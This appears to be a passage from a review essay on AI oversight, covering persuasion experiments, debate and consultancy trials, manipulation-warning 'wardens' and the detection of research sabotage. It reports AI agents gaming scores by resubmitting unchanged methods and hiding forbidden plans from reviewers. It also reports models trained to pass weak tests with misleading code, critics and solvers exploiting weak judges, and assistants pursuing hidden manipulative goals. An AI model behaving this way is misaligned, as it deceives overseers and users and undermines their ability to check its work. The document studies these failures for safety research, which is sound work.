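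AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' chains of thought, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. These diagnoses are convincing because the agents had written down what they were doing. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The model that confirmed each case was also the one running the agents, so it may share their blind spots.

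### Research without a score

Both Anthropic studies used problems whose results a program could score. Irving and his colleagues worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that both people and AI systems could miss errors in research that can't be scored this way.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

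The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those in the original work, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as real findings. The reviewers thought the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both limitations but consider the papers unambiguously poor. The study covered only two questions, which is too few to estimate how often agents would fail. But it shows that a system can be very good at raising a score and still be unable to tell when it has answered a question.

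The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, so they agreed with the people who knew the questions best on these two papers. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times. A fair test would also include good papers, to see whether the AI reviewers could recognise them.

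The agents made little use of this criticism. They mostly added caveats to their existing findings and carried on in the same direction. This matters for debate and recursive reward modelling because a critic can find the right flaw and the system it criticises can still fail to repair it. Someone then has to notice that the new version has the same fault, with only a caveat added.

### How the researchers explained the failure

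Kirgis and colleagues also wrote an expert explanation of the kind that AI systems are supposed to make obsolete. They went through the agents' logs to find out why the papers were bad, and identified five causes:

1. The agents misjudged how good a paper has to be before it is worth publishing.
2. They did not respond creatively when a reviewer criticised the design of the research.
3. They did not abandon approaches that were going nowhere. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
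4. They had a poor sense of their resources, and finished with more than half of their credit for using the model unspent.
5. They lost track of their instructions, including the limit on the length of the paper.

Anyone with the records can easily check some of this, such as how much money the agents spent or how long their papers were. "Poor judgement" describes the failure more than it explains it, and a critic could interpret the same logs differently. Perhaps the models were capable of the research but failed because of problems with the software that connected them to their tools and kept them working.

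Kirgis and colleagues tested whether the original software was the main cause of the problems. They repeated one of the two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, with the same limits on time and money. Most of the problems should have disappeared if the original software had been the main cause, but nearly all of them came back. The explanation therefore correctly predicted what a different system would do, and many explanations of AI behaviour are never tested that way.

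One repeat can't establish that the five causes are right. Kirgis and colleagues say only that it makes them more confident that the software was not to blame. They plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models. If those models use their whole budget and still write bad papers, poor use of resources was probably not an important cause.

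## Does the more persuasive explanation tend to be the true one?

Kirgis and colleagues could test their explanation by running a second system, but the bank's directors may be able to judge an explanation only by whether it convinces them. Being convinced is evidence that an explanation is true only to the extent that true explanations convince them more often than false ones. Suppose they hear 100 true explanations and 100 false ones, and believe 80 of the true ones and 60 of the false ones. Of the 140 they believe, 57% are true, only slightly more than the 50% of all the explanations they heard. If they believe 80 of each, being convinced is no evidence that an explanation is true.

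| True explanations that convince | False explanations that convince | Chance that a convincing explanation is true | Chance that an unconvincing one is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

The third row shows what very skilled explainers might do. The directors believe more of the true explanations than in the row above, but an explanation that convinces them is hardly more likely to be true than one that doesn't. In the last row, they would be right more often if they believed the explanations that failed to convince them instead. To find out which row describes real audiences, researchers have to measure how persuasive explanations are and also check whether they are true. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure persuasiveness much better than they check truth.

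### AI persuaders against human ones

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, committing to a plan before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the AI systems to argue by giving information.

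The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Their average effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
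| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were about as strong a human team as anyone could assemble for the task. They included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Those who came back for coaching spent two four-hour sessions with a training tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

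Speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

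The slowed-down AI differed from the normal one in length, delay and number of claims, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of claims, though that number did predict persuasion better than the number of words. Hackenburg and colleagues also don't establish why more claims would help. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular listener. Listeners may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility would be the worst for the bank, since an AI reviewer can easily lengthen its list.

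In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Fading would protect the directors less than it protects voters, because a board may vote the same afternoon, before the effect fades.

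These experiments covered political and charitable topics, and nobody in them was explaining why an AI system had done something. An opinion about policy isn't true or false in the way a diagnosis is, so the results can't be used to fill in the first two columns of the table of true and false explanations. Each participant also had only one persuader per conversation, and the human and AI persuaders argued for the same side. The experiments show that an AI system moves people further than a human debater does, but not which would win over a listener who heard them disagree.

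### What listeners can tell about accuracy

The factual claims behind a policy opinion can be checked, even though the opinion itself has no correct answer. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the persuaders' claims through an automated fact-checker and compared the results with what listeners thought. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 is perfect). False claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely with a change of opinion. So for single claims in a fast conversation, the two rates seem to be close to equal, as in the fourth row.

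Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The listener had little chance of noticing which kind she had, because at 37 claims in about 14 minutes, she would have had to check one roughly every 23 seconds.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but being able to inspect reasons in principle offers people little protection if new ones arrive faster than they can read them.

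An earlier study by much of the same team examined how tuning a model to persuade affects its accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Overall, 81% were accurate. The researchers tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. In one method, a reward model trained on earlier conversations predicted how far each of a dozen or more draft replies would move the listener, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction.

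| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply that the reward model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on examples of successful conversations | +0.3, which could be chance | +4.9 |
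| Telling the model to use made-up information | −0.7, which could be chance | −2.5 |

The first two changes made the models more persuasive and less accurate. The last row suggests that the false claims themselves didn't add the persuasion, because telling a model to invent things brought no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence raised its output to more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

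Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a similar pattern from studies of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, and the facts the others cited were not always true. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, so labeling a chatbot as AI may not be enough to make people discount what it says.

The 2025 study also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average system made 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about three times as many true claims and about seven times as many false ones. She might be better informed on some points, but she would have more false beliefs to act on and no good way to tell which ones were false.

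### Programs that pass the reader's tests

The researchers set out to make the models in those conversations persuasive, whereas Wen and colleagues never asked their models to persuade anyone. They ran a test with computer programs as well as their flawed one with long passages.

Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. In a pilot study, such evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for a human check. The students accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and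 wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, including tests not used in training. The programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts to check individually. One fooled its reader even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was tidy enough for readers to see the mistake.

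This is a small study of a 2024 model, and the researchers chose a reward that measured very little. It shows what such a reward can do, but not how often commercial training produces the same effect. Still, the bank's tests had the same kind of gap. A model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for actual correctness misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did little better than guessing on these programs. A detector that works on planted flaws may therefore miss flaws that training produces by accident.

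### When an explanation only makes people say yes

A good explanation should help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and people accept 70% of both kinds. They follow 56 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones. If adding explanations raises acceptance of both kinds to 85%, they follow 68 right ones and 17 wrong ones. The system's makers could truthfully report that explanations led people to follow more of its good advice, even though people became no better at telling good advice from bad.

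*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies had mostly tested explanations in settings where simply agreeing with the AI worked well. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

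Bansal and colleagues ran a fairer test, using tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Also explaining the alternative answer when the AI was unsure did not significantly help either.

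The same thing happens with newer language models, though some features of an answer help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from an invented assistant. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations.

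People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, which is too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that readers would treat a contradiction as a warning. Training may remove that warning. Before training, Wen and colleagues' question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators caught it. Afterwards, it defended its wrong answers consistently and backed some of them with invented statistics that readers found authoritative. That half of the study had faults, so it is better evidence that training can remove the warning than that it usually does.

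Sources are harder to fake convincingly if someone checks them. At the bank, the reviewer could link the claim that the database rejects duplicates to the setting that makes it do so. A director might not understand the setting, but she could ask someone independent of both sides to look at it. If nobody follows the link, it may only make the claim seem more credible.

### A model that warns the listener

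Developers could give the listener an AI adviser instead of changing the explanation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI model, the warden, that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user if it detects signs of manipulation. The warden can't block or rewrite anything.

Each of 120 participants made four decisions while chatting with an AI assistant. They chose between two job candidates, two business strategies and three investment funds, and decided which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four conversations, picked at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a fund with a high fee. It achieved the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

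The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. For example, the warden sometimes wrongly treated an honest assistant's discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that human overseers can introduce their own errors and biases while looking for the system's.

The trade-off still looks favourable. Suppose that honest and dishonest assistants are equally common, and that honest ones succeed 80% of the time without a warden. Then 55% of the assistants that succeed are honest. With the warden, honest assistants succeed 71.4% of the time and dishonest ones 30.4%, so 70% of those that succeed are honest. The advice people follow is therefore more likely to be sound with a warden, an improvement that none of the added explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment achieved.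 If nearly all assistants are honest, though, the false alarms could easily do more harm than the warnings prevent.

The warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant it watched. Wachowiak and colleagues compared wardens of different strengths in 9,408 simulated conversations, in which AI models also played the users. Dishonest assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. This suggests that spotting a manipulative conversation takes less skill than conducting one. But the simulated users were a poor guide to real people, and honest assistants' success rate fell more in the simulations, by 14.8 percentage points.

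These were ready-made models instructed to pursue a hidden goal, and they hadn't been trained to get past a warden. A system that learned from many conversations with a warden might find arguments that the warden didn't flag. The participants could also have worked out the right choice from the material they had, such as both candidates' profiles in the hiring decision. A warden could remind the bank's directors that the reviewer had offered no evidence about the database, but it couldn't determine from the conversation alone whether the database rejects duplicates.

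### How an expert's explanation might fare

None of these experiments had a human specialist explain an AI system's behaviour to officials, jurors or the public, so they don't directly test the prediction that experts will fail to persuade even when they are right. Any estimate has to rely on the closest indirect evidence.

Bansal and colleagues come closest in one respect, because experts wrote some of their explanations. But those explanations supported an answer without describing how the AI had reached it. They also brought no significant gain over showing only the AI's confidence, so expert authorship does not guarantee that an explanation will help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

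The 2026 persuasion experiments suggest that experts would persuade some people, but fewer than AI systems would. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, between 24% and 34% supported it after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group, compared with 48% after talking to an AI. The AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people with fairly low knowledge of the issue and 5.4 points among those with fairly high knowledge. Directors who can't read code would probably be in the low-knowledge group, although knowledge of software may not affect persuasion in the same way as knowledge of policy.

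In other respects, the bank's engineer is better placed than the debaters were. She can prepare her case in writing, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting and made people compose each message during the conversation. She can also speak to the directors in person, and they may have trusted her for years. The researchers note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that people may respond differently to someone they know. But her subject is more technical than a policy debate, so the directors may find her harder to follow.

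The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that the board in such a hearing could give the engineer and the AI reviewer the same word limit and the same time to reply. This would remove most of the reviewer's advantage in volume, whether the reviewer was right or wrong. The hearing would be fairer, but the directors would still need something that counts against false accounts more than true ones, such as a source that someone has checked.

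A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant a fault with a known cause in an AI system, then have a specialist and a second AI system each write one true and one false account of the fault. Each official would read one of the four accounts and say whether they believed it. The results would show how often officials believe true and false accounts from each kind of author. With about 80 readers per account, or 320 in all, the study would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a difference between belief rates of 80% and 60%.

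## Do weaker judges decide better with debate or AI assistance?

Debate is meant to help an official who would otherwise read only one account of a fault by adding an opponent who points out what is wrong with that account. Since 2022, researchers have run trials to test whether judges who hear both sides choose the right answer more often.

### What the trials compare

In the usual trial, a judge chooses between two answers to a question, and the researchers know which is right. They also put the judge at a disadvantage, since otherwise they would learn nothing about overseeing a more capable system. Some researchers hide information from the judge. They take questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories, and let the debaters read the story while the judge sees only the passages the debaters quote. Others hide nothing but choose judges who know less or reason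 less well than the debaters.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example of a debate about why a family is travelling through space, in a story the judge cannot read. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a woman who looks forward to a community full of babies. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, so the judge has to work out which one is relevant to the journey.

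A judge who has heard this exchange should do better than one who has read only the question, because she has learned something about the story, even if the opponent didn't help. To isolate the opponent's effect, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and often takes questions from the judge. They assign it the wrong answer half the time. The consultant has the same information as a debater, so the main difference is the missing opponent. Consultancy also resembles ordinary training on human approval, where a rater reads a response and nobody argues against it.

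Because the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who trusts it blindly does no better than chance. A judge who agreed with it 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, would get 45 of 50 honest cases right and 5 of 50 dishonest ones, or 50% overall. Consultancy is therefore a good test of whether judges can resist a persuasive lie, but it can be an easy comparison to beat, because developers wouldn't normally use a system that was wrong half the time. A 2024 trial led by Zachary Kenton also tried a version in which the AI system chose which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version was difficult to beat reliably in both that trial and its own.

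### Trials from 2022 to 2024

The models in these early trials were far weaker than those of 2026, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept using the trial designs.

| Trial | Debaters | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and others, 2022 | People | People | One or two turns of debate brought no significant gain |
| Michael and others, 2023 | People, and GPT-4 | People | Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but GPT-4 debaters didn't help |
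| Khan and others, 2024 | Language models | People and weaker models | Debate beat consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate |
| Kenton and others, 2024 | Language models | Weaker models | Debate beat consultancy, but did not consistently beat answering directly unless the judge lacked a text |

The first two trials both used human debaters and reached opposite results. Michael's team thought its debates worked because they were longer, more flexible and more interactive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' mistakes in human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

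In Khan's trial, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. Arnesen and colleagues say that the judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Some of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from the judge's unusual readiness to believe consultants. It was also unclear whether judges' accuracy in debates kept rising once the debaters were as strong as GPT-4.

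Arnesen and colleagues made the judge harder to persuade by training a version of GPT-4 Turbo on verdicts from earlier trials. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself. They rewarded it according to the judge's confidence in its side, without telling it which answers were right. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions still rose by 4 percentage points during this training. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge raised the consultant's success rate from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

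The conditions intermediate between consultancy and debate are the most informative part of the trial. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge considered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's speeches, for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Two separate consultancies, one for each answer, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
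| A debate in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

Hearing both sides, before either replied to the other, accounted for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate. Debates with one turn, which left no room for replies, worked as well as debates with two. This fits poorly with the rationale in the 2018 proposal, that debate would work because lies are easy to refute. The judge may have just picked the side with better evidence.

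Having an opponent during training does seem to have improved the arguments, though. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants came to quote less, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches came from their first. The debaters' methods also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. The consultants' methods transferred much less well, which suggests they had learned the weaknesses of the judge they trained with.

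### People with an AI assistant

A simpler idea is to let people question the AI system and decide for themselves. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

People answered 55% of questions correctly before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so they would have done better by copying its answers. The model's own answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people got 72 of those right. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have got roughly 100 questions wrong that the model had right.

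In 20 of the 72 successes, the model argued for the right answer after all, so the person's judgement contributed little. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. People can therefore detect some errors by asking good questions, but the suspicion that helps them do this also leads them to reject good advice.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, and generally moved less towards its answer. Extra scepticism is most useful when a system makes many mistakes. If the system were right 99% of the time, people would have few errors to catch and could end up doubting many correct answers.

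In a second study, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and some also received research guidance from GPT-4. The guidance didn't help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

These results cast doubt on the more hopeful trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with an assistant outscored both the assistant alone and people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer factual exam questions correctly when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they already knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

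Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and a model gets 60% right, both among those 20 and among the other 80. If she answers her 20 and copies the model's answers to the rest, she gets 68 right without evaluating any arguments. If the model gets 99% right, she would score 99.2% with the same strategy, so her knowledge adds almost nothing.

Wider research on people working with AI has found similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and when the AI was better, adding a person usually made results worse. The average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and others looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023.

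### The same debates before people and models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used stronger debaters and hid no text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They also used AI models as judges.

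| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

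For people, the debate figures correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. It is encouraging that more people switched to the right answer than away from it, but they started below 50%, and anything that made them doubt their first answer would have moved them back towards 50%. If 92 people chose their answers by tossing a coin, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. So the result is better evidence that debate can make people give up false beliefs than that it leads them to the truth.

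Judges were right more often when they were confident. In the pooled results for people who saw a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident. A developer could train on those verdicts and send the other questions back for more debate.

Adding more judges helped less than theory predicts for majority votes by independent judges. Small groups that voted were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion after the debate did not make human judges more accurate. In panels of three identical AI judges, those who held a correct minority view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who held an incorrect one switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Since the researchers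 had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, those judges may have been following instructions rather than finding the false arguments more convincing.

### When the verdict trains the debater

Besides helping a judge choose between two answers, developers want to use the judge's verdicts in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback).

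One copy of a model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, judged whether the answer was right. In this setup, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one version without a critic and another directly on the correct answers.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% with the answer key, and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Developers without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they could easily train past that point.

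The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 50 to 150 words, which left too little room to explain complicated errors properly. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. In a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

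The model exploited weaker judges sooner, but letting the solver reply to the criticism made up for this. Replies may therefore matter more in training than they did in Arnesen and colleagues' trial, at least when the judge is very weak and the critic has learned to mislead it.

### Rewarding the truth as the gap grows

A judge's accuracy doesn't always show whether a method rewards honesty. Suppose an AI system chooses its own side, is right 95% of the time, and has a judge who believes everything it says. The judge is also right 95% of the time, but the system would be rewarded just as much for lying. Now suppose the judge hears debates instead and picks the right side 77% of the time. Her verdicts are less accurate, but a debater wins 77% of the time when it argues for the right side and only 23% when it argues for the wrong one, so training favours arguing for the truth.

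Sudhir and others (2025) built a benchmark around this distinction. According to Recchia and colleagues, the paper criticises the use of consultancy with assigned answers as a comparison, and proposes measuring how much incentive an oversight method gives AI systems to tell the truth instead of deceiving the judge. A developer choosing a training method should care about this at least as much as about accuracy. But an honesty score applies only to the systems and judges tested, and a method's advantage could disappear with an AI system that is better at deceiving judges.

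The study by Engels and colleagues addresses that problem by varying the capability gap. It rated each side's strength with scores like those used in chess. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, its four games included debate, a war game and Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their identity, and oversight succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. Most other trials cover only one or a few gaps, so a good result may be weak evidence about a wider gap. The ratings measure skill at a particular game, however, and nobody knows what rating a future system would have at misleading its overseers about its own research.

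### Finding sabotaged research

The most recent test is closer to the work that developers hope to hand over to AI. In a research note of 17 November 2026, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to tell sound machine-learning research projects from secretly sabotaged versions, a task that people also find hard. The score is AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

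Debate brought little or no benefit over a judge working alone. Splitting the search among many parallel agents, each investigating a different narrow possibility, scored about 0.09 higher than the lone judge, but the difference was within the noise. The benchmark contains only nine projects and their sabotaged variants, so a real improvement could be hard to confirm.

A gain of that size would be valuable if it held up. The best single model tested in *research sabotage in ml codebases*, which introduced the benchmark, scored 0.77. Raising that to 0.86 would cut wrongly ranked pairs from 23 in every 100 to 14.

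Debate and AI assistance suit different difficulties, which might explain the result. Debate helps a judge decide whether an alleged flaw is real, but somebody has to find the flaw first. If neither debater has looked in the right file, the debate won't reveal it. The bank would have the same problem if neither the engineer nor the AI reviewer had noticed the missing check. Yudelson and colleagues' work is still under way, so the finding that debate failed here may change.

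### Why the results differ

Experiments that hide a text from the judge probably make debate look better than it would be in practice. A judge who is only missing a passage from a story can use it once someone quotes it, but the bank's directors could read the relevant lines of the payment program and still not understand them. Carro and colleagues' trial is closer to the directors' situation, and its gains are less certain than those in the hidden-story experiments.

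Even when no information is hidden from the judge, the debaters need some other advantage. Carro and colleagues cite a finding by Elasky and others (2026) that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers code and logic problems, recommends checking for this advantage before using debate to produce training rewards. It also recommends confirming that the judge responds to criticism by checking for itself instead of taking the critic's word. Most of the benefit in its tests came from the critic's first message, and removing the later replies made almost no difference.

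Experiments with debaters that have only been instructed to debate, not trained to, can overstate or understate the benefit of debate. Developers train language models to be truthful, so a model told to defend a false answer may argue it badly and make the truth look more persuasive than it is. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep to a consistent position because both might otherwise have drifted towards the same one. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that the main benefit of debate appeared during training, which an experiment without training would miss.

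How much a debate helps depends as much on the judge as on the debaters. In Carro and colleagues' trial, Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before the debate, so it had little room to improve, while the human judges had a lot. A very small model may also fail to benefit, because it can't follow the argument. Results from model judges are cheap to collect, but these differences make them a poor substitute for trials with people.

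Some researchers think debate's competitive format is the problem. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI consultants work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. The paper reports that judges' accuracy improved by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. The method is attractive when the judge is weak, because she has less persuasion to resist. But a consultant that gains from the judge's mistakes has a reason to steer the discussion towards a point that doesn't settle the question, so the method would need testing with consultants trained to do that.

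### What a test beyond human ability would need

In all these trials, the researchers could mark the judge's verdict because they knew the right answer. To test debate between systems that surpass every expert, they would need questions that no expert could answer but whose answers someone could later confirm. In mathematics, they could take statements that an AI system has settled with a machine-checked proof, hide the proof, and have two systems argue before a mathematician about whether each statement is true. Forecasts would also work, since events eventually settle them. Neither test would show whether debate helps people judge a research plan, since no one may ever know the right verdict on it.

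The debaters would need training to win with either answer, in front of judges like the ones who will eventually rely on them. The debates would also have to be much longer than three turns of 100 words, since an obfuscated argument with a thousand steps wouldn't fit. Researchers could repeat the test with weaker and weaker judges to see how quickly accuracy falls. A steady decline would give them some basis for estimating accuracy when the gap between judges and debaters is wider, but a sudden collapse would be a reason not to extrapolate.

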